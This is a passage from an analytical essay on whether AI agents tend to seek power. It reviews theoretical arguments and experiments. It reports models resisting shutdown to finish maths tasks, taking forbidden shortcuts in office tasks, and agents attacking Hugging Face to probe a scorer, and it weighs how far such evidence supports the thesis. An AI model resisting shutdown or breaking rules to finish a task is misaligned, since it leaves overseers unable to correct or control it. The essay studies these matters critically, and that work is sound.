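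Absolute power is probably unattainable, so Tarsney extends the point to near-absolute power. Suppose a silver ticket gives its holder a 98 per cent chance of the dish she names and a 1 per cent chance of each of the others. If utilities are spread evenly as before, about 98 per cent of customers prefer it to both the red and the blue tickets. The allergic customer is an exception, because the silver ticket gives her a small chance of pie. Tarsney allows for such exceptions when he says that near-absolute power will tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or they stand to lose a great deal by seeking it.

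How much this exception matters depends on what the world is like when the agent acts. If a machine's abilities give it a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, an observer can predict much of what it will do while knowing little about its goals. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which many agents hold power and even the strongest can't expect anything close to complete control. People who seek power in such a world take great risks and give up things they may want, such as a quiet private life. In that case, he thinks, the convergence results may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

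Seeking absolute power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has less because the others have it too. One agent's power comes partly at the expense of others' when they want different things and won't give way. A forecast that a machine will seek power *over people* needs this further assumption about conflict.

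### Plans or psychology

Some writers think these questions about agents miss the point, because the danger lies in the plans themselves. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the AI-risk writer Bensinger (2023) imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some hugely ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a fast-running computer emulation of a human brain. He claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. In his view, "the danger is in the cognitive work" rather than in some special feature of the agent.

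If he is right, a forecast hardly needs the first and last assumptions on the list above. We wouldn't have to ask what a machine values, because almost anything that accomplished the task would do so lethally.

Alexander Turner, whose theorems count shuffled reward functions, replies that this argument is about something other than instrumental convergence, which is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions. Bensinger claims that most successful *plans* for a hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Turner argues that both claims depend on what he calls AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system chooses its next action.

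Suppose that eight plans would cure a disease and that seven of them would poison a river. A machine that picks one of the eight at random has a seven in eight chance of poisoning the river. A machine that checks each plan and discards the harmful ones will never poison it, if its checks are reliable. Both machines have the same plans available, so we can't predict what will happen to the river from the list of plans alone. To say that a machine draws plans at random, with extra weight for short ones, is to make an assumption about how it chooses.

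Turner grants that the world limits what any agent can do. If the best plan that poisons a river has a 95 per cent chance of curing the disease and the best plan that doesn't has a 90 per cent chance, an agent that refuses to poison rivers gives up five percentage points. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. The world determines the size of the loss, but whether an agent will accept it depends on the agent. The danger would lie wholly in the task only if there were no safe way to succeed.

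One reader of Turner's argument defended the opposing view with an example from physics. Someone who slides a door shut between two equal containers of gas will almost certainly not trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side. The usual explanation is that very few arrangements of particles are so lopsided. We don't need to study how she closes the door, although a device that tracked the particles and opened and shut the door fast enough could in principle produce a lopsided result. The proportion of dangerous plans might similarly explain what machines will do.

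The example shows that counting possibilities can be a good first approximation, but it works there because how people shut doors has nothing to do with where the particles are. Developers try to make their systems avoid harmful plans, so a system's choices do depend on which plans are harmful, and we need to know how well the developers succeed. Turner allows a weaker conjecture, which is about training and would be a serious reason for worry if true. It holds that training a system intensively to succeed may by default produce one that picks dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

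Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, calls a type of strategy convergent if the best strategies for most *compactly describable* goals are likely to be of that type. It adds that two very powerful chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different solutions. This explains why forecasts might improve as agents become more capable. But this reasoning applies to agents that look for the best strategy and follow it, and limiting the definition to compactly describable goals is a choice about which goals to count.

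### One goal or many

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that such arguments can forecast much. He takes the risk of power-seeking AI seriously, but he objects to treating a vague argument about incentives as proof that AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

Amodei thinks this argument rests on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it strictly by calculating consequences. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that the models are far more complicated. He also thinks that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out to be wrong.

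A critic replied in an online discussion that instrumental convergence provides precise and useful models in economics, biology, computer security and other fields. This claim has some merit. An economist can predict that a shopkeeper will cut her prices when a rival opens next door, without knowing what she wants the money for. A security manager locks the server room without asking what an intruder would do with the passwords.

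These forecasts work partly because something has already selected the agents. Shops that ignore money tend to close, and a security manager worries only about people who try to break in. Biologists can predict that a seedling will grow towards the light, although it has no goals, because seedlings that didn't do so left fewer descendants. Whether the same reasoning extends to AI depends on what selects the systems. We should expect more systems that gather resources if customers and companies reward them, and fewer if developers scrap them, though scrapping only selects against the systems that developers catch.

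The critic also argued that it proves little if these models fail to predict how current AI systems behave, because current systems aren't powerful enough yet. In the critic's view, a system that never sought power would be too weak for the most ambitious tasks, or else somebody could build a stronger one that did. The second claim is a forecast about competition between developers, and it may well be right. The first can be tested only if we can measure how powerful a system is without considering whether it seeks power. Otherwise, any system that didn't seek power could be dismissed as too weak.

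Another participant in the discussion described a capable system that might not seek power. A programming agent could be trained to maximise the probability that a piece of software gets written, or it could be trained just to write code. The first agent might notice that taking over the world would help. The second might understand this too but not act on it, as a person might with an argument for seeking world domination.

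Other defenders object to the word "hidden". A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online response to the essay, calls the single-minded agent a "carefully argued conclusion". The argument is that an agent with several goals can still behave as if it had one. If some goals run out of room for improvement sooner than others, an agent with enough resources will spend almost everything on the goal that runs out last.

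Suppose an agent cares about a garden and a library. Spending *x* on the garden is worth 1 − e⁻ˣ to it, and spending *y* on the library is worth *y*/(1 + *y*). Both values approach 1, but the garden's does so much faster. With 10 units to spend, the agent does best by putting about 39 per cent into the garden. With 1,000 units, it puts in only 1.4 per cent, and an observer would think it cared only about the library.

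But the garden's value has risen from about 0.98 to more than 0.99999, because 1.4 per cent of a large budget is more than 39 per cent of a small one. If the garden stood for human welfare, people would do very well under an agent that looked obsessed with something else. The commenter may be right that rich agents will often look single-minded, but how people fare depends on whether the agent cares about their welfare at all.

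### Relabelled goals and actual agents

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't assume any particular goal, because they count the ways rewards can be shuffled among states. Thorstad calls such shuffles "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has. If an agent values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2, it will let people shut it down, even though it would behave differently if someone swapped the numbers.

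Thorstad thinks the most natural defence is that such an agent is lucky. With slightly different training, it could easily have had one of the other arrangements, most of which favour staying on. He answers with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have turned out that way.

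Adding more crimes to the list makes the trouble with counting clearer. Suppose he could also blackmail the lady, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. There are now 24 ways of assigning the four numbers to the four acts, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. The share of assignments that favour crime has risen from 50 per cent, when robbery was the only crime, to 75 per cent, but the lady is in no more danger than before.

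This is a good objection to using the count to describe an agent we know something about. A similar count gives a one in 13 chance that the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace. That figure is right for someone who knows nothing about the order of the cards, but not for someone who saw the dealer put an ace on top. Developers choose the data and rewards that shape a machine, so they have at least some information about what it will do.

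Thorstad also argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But the agent might well reach that conclusion and still not care, just as a con artist often understands very well what would be good for his victims without caring about it. Thorstad can predict that the agent will accept shutdown only if training affects what it values as well as what it knows, which is also an assumption about AI psychology.

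Tarsney considers what follows if we know nothing about an agent's attitude toward seeking power. The agent might dislike it so strongly that it would refuse even when power would serve its other goals, so we could no longer be certain that it would take any particular option. But given our ignorance, it is natural to think that the agent is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it. These possibilities might cancel out, leaving a random agent still more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Tarsney says that settling this would take another paper, and that he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI agents as random.

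### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who both worked at the AI company DeepMind, tried to account for training in the theorems. They agree that training shapes an agent's goals, and that an agent may not learn to want the reward its designers had in mind. They therefore consider only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been the best possible.

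In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of getting to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then ask what a trained agent would do if it could shut itself down in a new situation. Suppose a robot is in an unfamiliar building with an off switch and three rooms, and can't return to any place it saw in training. Its training puts no limits on how much it values these four states, so we can shuffle the four values without leaving the training-compatible set. Their argument builds on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which extended the counting argument to many agents that don't choose optimally, as long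 as changing their goals can redirect their choices.

The robot can collect the reward for being off only once, but it can collect a room's reward at every step for as long as it stays there. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, staying in a room forever is worth ten times that room's reward. Suppose the four rewards are 40, 3, 2 and 1. The robot switches itself off only if the 40 belongs to the off state, which happens in a quarter of the arrangements. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it never does, because even when being off is worth 4, staying in the best room is worth 3 × 10 = 30. In general, if the robot can keep revisiting *n* states and cares enough about the future, it avoids shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals, which is three quarters for three rooms and 90 per cent for nine.

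The theorem lets us forecast an agent's behavior in a new situation without knowing its goal. However, it depends on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list and would like others to relax. One is that no reward is negative. If we subtract 5 from each of the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, they become −1, −2, −3 and −4. The robot then gets a total reward of at least −4 for being off and at most −10 for staying on, so it switches itself off in every arrangement.

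They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. CoinRun casts doubt on the random choice. If the agent's values in new levels had nothing to do with its training, it would have been as likely to run into a corner as to run to the end. Instead it ran to the end, which its designers hadn't intended but which was a recognisable extension of what it had learned. Similarly, a robot that learned to value or to avoid orderly shutdowns in one building might do the same in the next.

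*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how agents treat human intervention, reaches a similar verdict. It describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as mathematical rather than experimental, and says that the result replaces an idealisation about optimal behaviour with one about goals that fit the training. The result shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown. How often training produces such goals is a separate question, and *The Veto Variable* says it is still an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

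## What would count against the thesis, and what tests have found

Researchers can test either half of Bostrom's sentence on real systems, but each half needs a different kind of experiment. To test whether a resource is useful, they give an agent more of it and check whether the agent achieves its goals more often. James Lind's scurvy trial was a test of this kind, because he gave the sailors lemons himself. To test whether agents pursue a resource, researchers leave it within reach and watch whether the agents try to get it.

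Only a test of usefulness can count for or against the weak thesis. If a machine lets people switch it off, that is evidence against the pursuit claim, but the machine might still have achieved more by staying on. Nor does seeing an agent seek something show that the thing is useful to it, since a man may fill his house with old newspapers that do him no good.

### A trial with 100 goals

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether money is useful to a software agent that runs errands. She lists 100 goals, such as hiring a wedding hall, finding boat varnish and composing a poem about the sea. The agent attempts each goal many times with a budget of £10 and many times with £1,000. With the larger budget, it does better on 62 goals, equally well on 30 and worse on 8, perhaps because it wastes time comparing expensive products.

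This result has different consequences for three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **More money never hurts.** The 8 goals refute this, and a single one would have been enough.
- **More money helps with nearly all goals.** This is false too, because the money failed to help with 38 of them.
- **More money helps with most goals.** The result supports this, since 62 is more than half.

The case of the driver who gained by losing his steering wheel doesn't count against the weak thesis, because it is a counterexample only to the first kind of claim and the weak thesis makes only the third.

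The researcher has to decide what "helps" means before she sees the results. If it means "does no harm", money helps with 92 of the 100 goals, and the second claim looks true after all. A defender who used the word in its ordinary sense before the trial can't switch to this weaker sense afterwards.

She also has to allow for luck. Suppose the agent achieves a goal half the time, whatever its budget. If it tries only once with each budget, there is a one in four chance that it will succeed with £10 and fail with £1,000, and the money will seem to have done harm, so she needs many attempts at each goal. And if her 100 goals are a random sample from a much larger collection, the share of that collection that money helps with could easily be anywhere from about 52 to 72 per cent. A count of 55 would not have shown that money helps with most goals in the collection.

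The count depends even more on which goals she wrote down. Suppose 60 of them involve buying something, and money helped with 55 of those. The other 40, like the poem, involve no purchases, and money helped with only 7. Another researcher might write down 20 goals that involve purchases and 80 that don't. If money helps with the same proportion of each kind, it will help with about 32 of the second researcher's goals, and she will conclude that the weak thesis is false. By changing the mix, a researcher could get any figure between about 18 and 92 per cent, even if every measurement were correct.

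No list of goals is neutral, but some ways of choosing one are fairer than others. In a small artificial world, the researcher can draw goals at random from all possible end states, much like Tarsney's lottery. Outside such worlds, she could take a random sample of the tasks that people give to AI systems. That would test whether money helps with the goals such systems are likely to have, but she would learn little about all possible goals. She could also ask people who don't know what she is testing to write the list. Whatever method she uses, she has to choose the goals before she finds out which ones money helps with.

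### Excuses that come too late

Suppose money had helped with only 40 of the 100 goals in the trial. A defender of the thesis might reply that the agent wasn't rational enough to use the money well. If he excludes 25 goals on which it spent foolishly, money helped with 40 of the remaining 75, or 53 per cent, which counts as "most". But if he treats every failure as proof of foolish spending, only the 40 successes will remain, and no trial could refute the thesis.

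The defender can reasonably assume that an agent must be able to use a resource to benefit from it. Money is no use to someone who doesn't know what it is. But he is inferring the agent's foolishness from the same results he wants to explain away. He could instead specify before the trial which agents count as competent, for example by giving them a bookkeeping test and excluding those that fail. He would then have to accept the result if a competent agent did badly.

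When an agent fails to pursue a resource in a test, a common excuse is that the resource wasn't worth the time or effort needed to get it. Suppose an agent has an hour to finish a job and ignores a faster computer that would take ten minutes to set up. If we infer that the setup must have taken too long to be worthwhile, we will never find an agent that ignores a resource worth having. But if the researcher had established in advance that the faster computer would save half an hour, that the agent knew this, and that it had no other reason to avoid the computer, its failure to use the computer would count against the pursuit claim.

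An after-the-fact excuse may still be true. To find out, researchers have to turn it into a prediction and run another test. Critics of the pursuit claim have to do the same, because they can always say that a machine that resisted shutdown had misunderstood its instructions or was playing a part.

### When more thinking makes answers worse

Computing power is a standard example of a convergent resource. Reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, can use more or less of it on each question. Researchers call this test-time compute and usually measure it by the length of the reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more test-time compute makes the answers worse. They controlled how much reasoning a model did and then checked its accuracy, so they were testing whether the extra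 compute was useful.

In one task, a model read that it had an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about things like probabilities, and had to say how many fruits it had. The answer to all 2,500 questions was two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 per cent with the longest reasoning. When the distractions were pieces of computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. It tried to use all the information in the question, and longer reasoning gave it more chances to get stuck on the irrelevant parts.

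In another task, the models had to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed the problem. Whether the extra computation was harmful therefore depended on the situation, even with the same model and the same goal.

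These results refute the claim that more computation never hurts. They don't show that more computation fails to help with most goals, because Gema and colleagues built or selected their tasks to find failures. On several standard sets of arithmetic problems, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Even on the counting questions with computer code, OpenAI's o3 did better with a larger reasoning budget.

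Some of the largest falls in accuracy are also poor evidence that extra computation caused them. Besides setting budgets, Gema and colleagues asked models each question five times without mentioning a budget, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. On questions with five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 model fell from 70 per cent in its shortest answers to 30 per cent in its longest. But a model may write more because it is already confused. When the researchers set the budget themselves, R1 didn't show this fall.

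A defender of the weak thesis could say that a rational agent would count the fruit, answer "two" and leave the rest of its budget unused. This is fair if he said from the start that the thesis was about ideal reasoners. Good's theorem makes a similar assumption about how agents use information. But he can't then use the thesis to predict what would help Claude Opus 4, which is not an ideal reasoner. The prompts also pressed the models to think for longer, with phrases like "think harder", so the models weren't entirely free to ignore the extra computation.

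### Influence and success

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, studied empowerment, which is closer to power. It measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, each half the time, and a lamp then turns red or green. If one button always gives red and the other always gives green, an observer who learns which button was pressed goes from even odds to certainty about the colour, and the agent's empowerment is one bit. If the colour doesn't depend on the button, the agent's empowerment is zero.

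Song and colleagues estimate empowerment from records of what an agent actually did, so an agent gets no credit for options it never uses. Tarsney's definition of power, by contrast, concerns the outcomes an agent *could* bring about. The estimate doesn't use the agent's goals or rewards, so any link between empowerment and success is an empirical fact, not a consequence of the definition. There was a mathematical reason to expect a link, because if rewards are spread evenly over the possible states, an agent's empowerment sets a minimum for its average reward.

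The researchers began with two games, described to the agents in words. In one, the agent moves around a small grid of squares with boxes in the way. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers chose each goal, a target square or a target arrangement of disks, at random. Agents earned less reward when they took longer to reach the goal, and those with more empowerment collected more reward on average.

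Some of these comparisons test usefulness in the full sense. Song and colleagues let the same model remember zero, one, two or three of its previous steps, and both its empowerment and its performance improved as its memory grew. Without step-by-step reasoning, agents' empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and their performance fell too. So reasoning helped with these random goals, although too much of it hurt performance on Gema and colleagues' counting questions.

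The comparisons between different models are weaker evidence, because a more capable model may both influence its surroundings more and succeed more often without the influence causing the success. Giving a less capable model more influence may not help it succeed.

Song and colleagues then tested four models on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment tended to do better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 (1 would mean identical orderings). When they pooled the results from all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39. In separate customer-service tasks for an airline, three versions of the Qwen model with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, and their rewards rose in the same order.

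There were three clear exceptions, and the researchers have an explanation for each:

- **A shopping site.** Empowerment and success were unrelated. Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part was reasoning about prices, so more influence over the site was no help.
- **One model on a copy of Reddit.** Qwen had high empowerment but did badly. In 40 per cent of its runs it had wandered off to websites outside the test, where it could do many things that had nothing to do with its task.
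- **Customer service for a shop.** The smaller the model, the more empowerment it had. All three models failed almost every task, with success rates of 3 to 7 per cent. The smaller ones invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages, and the estimate counted this variety as influence.

These explanations are plausible, and the researchers could point to the stray visits and invalid commands in their records, but they offered all three after seeing the results. If we set aside every case where empowerment didn't go with success, the correlation can't fail. Song and colleagues could make the explanation about the shop a fair one by announcing before their next test that they will ignore any task on which every model succeeds less than, say, 10 per cent of the time. To use their explanation of the shopping site in the same way, they would need to identify in advance which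 tasks depend mostly on reasoning.

If only influence that serves the task counts as power, power is again useful by definition and the thesis can't be tested. So we can't conclude that Qwen's stray visits gave it no real power just because they did nothing for its task.

### Scenarios on paper

Most experiments that mention instrumental convergence test pursuit. For their 2025 benchmark, InstrumentalEval, Yufei He and colleagues described 76 situations to a language model and asked what the model would do. The situations fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing to share people's aims, and deception. A second model judges whether each answer shows the relevant behaviour. Since the answers are only text, the benchmark measures a model's stated behaviour.

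*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. The developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers. In the last stage they used reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. If training a system to achieve objectives makes it seek power, the behaviour should become more common in this last stage.

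The behaviour became more common early in training, then less common. The judge flagged 19 of the 76 answers after the first stage (25 per cent), 29 after the second and 35 early in the third (46 per cent), but only 9 from the finished model (12 per cent). Of the situations that produced the behaviour after the first stage, 13 no longer did so in the finished model, while 3 others did. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell between those two points, from 36 to 22 per cent.

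The judging makes the early peak doubtful. Alparslan and colleagues had another model judge the same answers, and at the peak the two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of them. If one judge flags 46 per cent of answers and the other flags answers at random, they will agree up to 54 per cent of the time. The judges agreed on 88 per cent of the finished model's answers, but the first judge had flagged only 9 of them, so a second judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with it just as often.

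The situations may also invite the behaviour. One asks the model to describe its plans for a climate conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests discreet steps may only be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues found that such differences in wording explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, but not the fall between the first stage and the finished model.

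This is evidence against the simple prediction that reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to seek power. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the prediction failed because a reward for a correct sum gives a model little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. A defender of the pursuit claim could give the same explanation, but would then have to predict that, in another experiment, the behaviour would increase when developers reward a model for long tasks in which resources and survival do help.

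Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on what models say. In one experiment in *Survive at All Costs* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made a risky choice in 8.2 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 46.4 per cent when researchers added a few sentences stressing its mission and telling it that it would "become nothing" once people shut it down. Appeals to the model's own value raised the rate only to 14.6 per cent, and appeals to its long-term interests only to 17.5 per cent. Because the most effective addition mentioned both the mission and the threat, we can't tell which of them raised the rate.

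Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being turned off. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of answers expressing willingness to be turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent, for o3. Such answers are even weaker evidence that a model tries to stay on than answers about what it would do, and they are no evidence about whether staying on would be useful.

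### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Other researchers have put models in situations where they can act. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still reached later problems.

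This tests whether models pursue staying on. The design guarantees that staying on would be useful, since a model can't solve problems after a shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it.

The results varied greatly with the instructions. When told to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent, while telling it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 per cent.

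Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They based this view on the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar experiment, where they counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs under the original instructions and in 84 per cent when the prompt included an advance instruction to allow a shutdown. Its reasoning often included the suspicion that the warning was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

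They then tested their explanation. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Like Song and colleagues with the shopping site, the researchers had first explained their results after seeing them, but they then turned that explanation into a prediction that could have failed.

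In another version, the order to shut down came only after the models had finished the maths, and all three complied every time. This counts against the idea that they valued survival for its own sake, and one of the Palisade researchers has agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task. But it fits the idea that they valued survival as a means. Russell's coffee robot would also comply once it had delivered the coffee, because it would then have no reason to stay on.

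So the DeepMind researchers' explanation doesn't refute the pursuit claim. In an online discussion of their work, one critic argued that the models had followed exactly the reasoning that worries people, because they tried to avoid a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. The critic added that clearer instructions merely gave the models a stronger reason to comply. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, the researcher argued, people can include a rule about shutdown in them, which would be much harder if the model had its own goal that it carried from task to task.

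Both points seem right, and they cover different cases. If the critic is right, we should expect models to tend to resist when they have unfinished work and no clear order to stop. Given the DeepMind results, we should expect a clear order to usually be enough, at least for these models in this situation. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals, and that what serves one of them need not serve them all together. Staying on helped the models with the maths but prevented them from obeying the order.

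Thorstad doubts that the experiment tells us much about catastrophes. None of the models would have done significant harm by staying on, and twelve of the thirteen nearly always complied once they had clear instructions. He is right that the experiment has almost no bearing on the catastrophic pursuit claim. It is better evidence for the ordinary pursuit claim, since three models from two companies resisted in most runs when they had no instructions about allowing a shutdown.

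Experiments with more dramatic situations are also hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier work, discusses one that placed 16 models in a crisis where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goals. A model that takes the only available solution may be trying to solve the problem rather than to survive. The review concludes that such experiments can't yet distinguish models that pursue survival as a means to their goals from models that follow simpler habits triggered by the situation. The self-preservation experiments it covers also tested only reactions to an immediate threat, not whether a model would gather resources in advance.

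### Changing how useful the shortcut is

The best way to test whether usefulness causes pursuit is to change how useful something is and nothing else. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices* with seven realistic office tasks, such as finishing analyses before a computer goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

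The versions differed in whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it would help, and whether the official procedure worked. There were 210 runs of each version, and four of the versions are particularly informative:

| **Rules on the shortcut** | **Would it help?** | **Official procedure** | **Runs in which models took it** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Yes | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden | Yes | Blocked | 37 |
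| Permitted | Yes | Works | 17 |
| Permitted | No | Works | 1 |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that usefulness affects what models pursue. Both versions permitted the shortcut, but models took it in 17 runs when it was useful and in only 1 when it was useless. The records of the runs also support this, since the researchers confirmed that models took a shortcut for the sake of the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official procedure first.

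But when the official procedure was blocked, making the shortcut the only way to finish the task, the models still didn't use it in 173 of 210 runs. They may not have found it in some of these runs, but in others they chose to obey the rule. In one of those, GPT-5.5 reported that it couldn't finish the job and stopped.

The models also differed greatly. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in any version. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Someone who knew only that the shortcut was useful would have made the same forecast for all ten models and been badly wrong about most of them.

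Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to how often they took the shortcut, and adding that their own existence was at stake made almost none. This is very different from the jump that *Survive at All Costs* reports for Qwen3-8B. The two experiments used different models and different situations, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. A model's response to a threat in one experiment may not appear in another.

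A low rate of pursuit means little if the test would have missed the behaviour. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking, checked for this by ordering Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and go beyond its assigned tasks. The model that judged the results flagged all 40 runs, so it can recognise power-seeking that was explicitly ordered. It might still miss subtler behaviour, and the check doesn't measure how often it would flag a run without power-seeking. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided some of these problems by writing programs that inspect the computer after each run to see whether the model took the shortcut.

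Evidence about pursuit also comes from real incidents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. An incident can show that agents sometimes go to great lengths for something useful, but not how often, because nobody has counted the similar occasions on which nothing happened.

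Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They showed that models are more likely to do something when it helps with their current task. The thesis also claims that agents with very different goals will seek the same things. To test that, researchers could give the same agent 100 different goals, put the same resource within its reach each time, and count how often the agent tried to get the resource.

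## What a nearly certain claim can add to an argument about AI

An experiment of that kind could change people's minds about what agents pursue. The weak thesis seems less likely to change anyone's mind about AI, because people on both sides already accept its milder readings. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments from instrumental convergence to catastrophe fail, but he already agrees that money is useful, so that claim gives him no new reason to worry.

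### How far certainty can move an opinion

Probability theory makes this worry exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry describes the view that a person's degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability. The view includes a rule called conditionalisation, which says that when someone learns that a claim *T* is true, her new confidence in a conclusion *C* should equal her old confidence in *C* given *T*, written P(C|T).

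Let *T* be the weak thesis, and let *C* be the conclusion that a company's new machine will try to get more computing power than its owners have given it. By definition,

P(C|T) = P(C and T) / P(T).

The probability that *C* and *T* are both true can't be higher than the probability that *C* is true, so

P(C|T) ≤ P(C) / P(T).

Suppose an engineer at the company is 99 per cent confident in *T* and 10 per cent confident in *C*. If she becomes certain of *T*, her confidence in *C* can rise to at most 0.10/0.99, or about 10.1 per cent.

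Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, with *T* true in 990 of them and *C* true in 100. When the engineer becomes certain of *T*, she crosses out the 10 in which it is false. If *C* was false in all 10, she is left with 100 cases of *C* out of 990, or 10.1 per cent. If *C* was true in all 10, she is left with 90 out of 990, or 9.1 per cent. Her probability for *C*, which started at 10 per cent, must therefore end up between 9.1 and 10.1 per cent.

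Even the tiny rise to 10.1 per cent assumes that the machine would never seek computing power if the weak thesis were false. But Carlsmith mentions that a system could still come to want power for its own sake, because having power correlated with good performance during its training.

The bound is much looser for doubtful claims. If the engineer had been only 50 per cent confident in *T*, learning it could have doubled her confidence in *C* to 20 per cent. Some readings of the weak thesis are doubtful. For example, she might be only 70 per cent sure that money would help with most of the goals that engineers will give to machines, after accounting for what the machines must give up to get it. Learning that this was true could raise her confidence in *C* to 14.3 per cent. But if she reads the thesis as true by definition, she is presumably certain of it already, so hearing it again can't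 change her confidence in *C*.

### Taking the premise away

An argument can depend on a claim that is too familiar to change anyone's mind. Suppose a surgeon is 99 per cent confident that the hospital's electricity will stay on and 90 per cent confident that an operation will succeed. If the hospital guarantees the electricity, her confidence in the operation can rise to at most 90.9 per cent. But if the hospital warns her that the electricity will fail, she will cancel the operation.

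Tarsney lists the other claims we would need to accept to get from convergent power-seeking to a risk of catastrophe. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that intelligence doesn't commit an agent to any particular final goals, so a very capable machine need not care about human welfare. Another is that it is hard to give a machine the values we want, or at least to be confident that we have done so before we deploy it.

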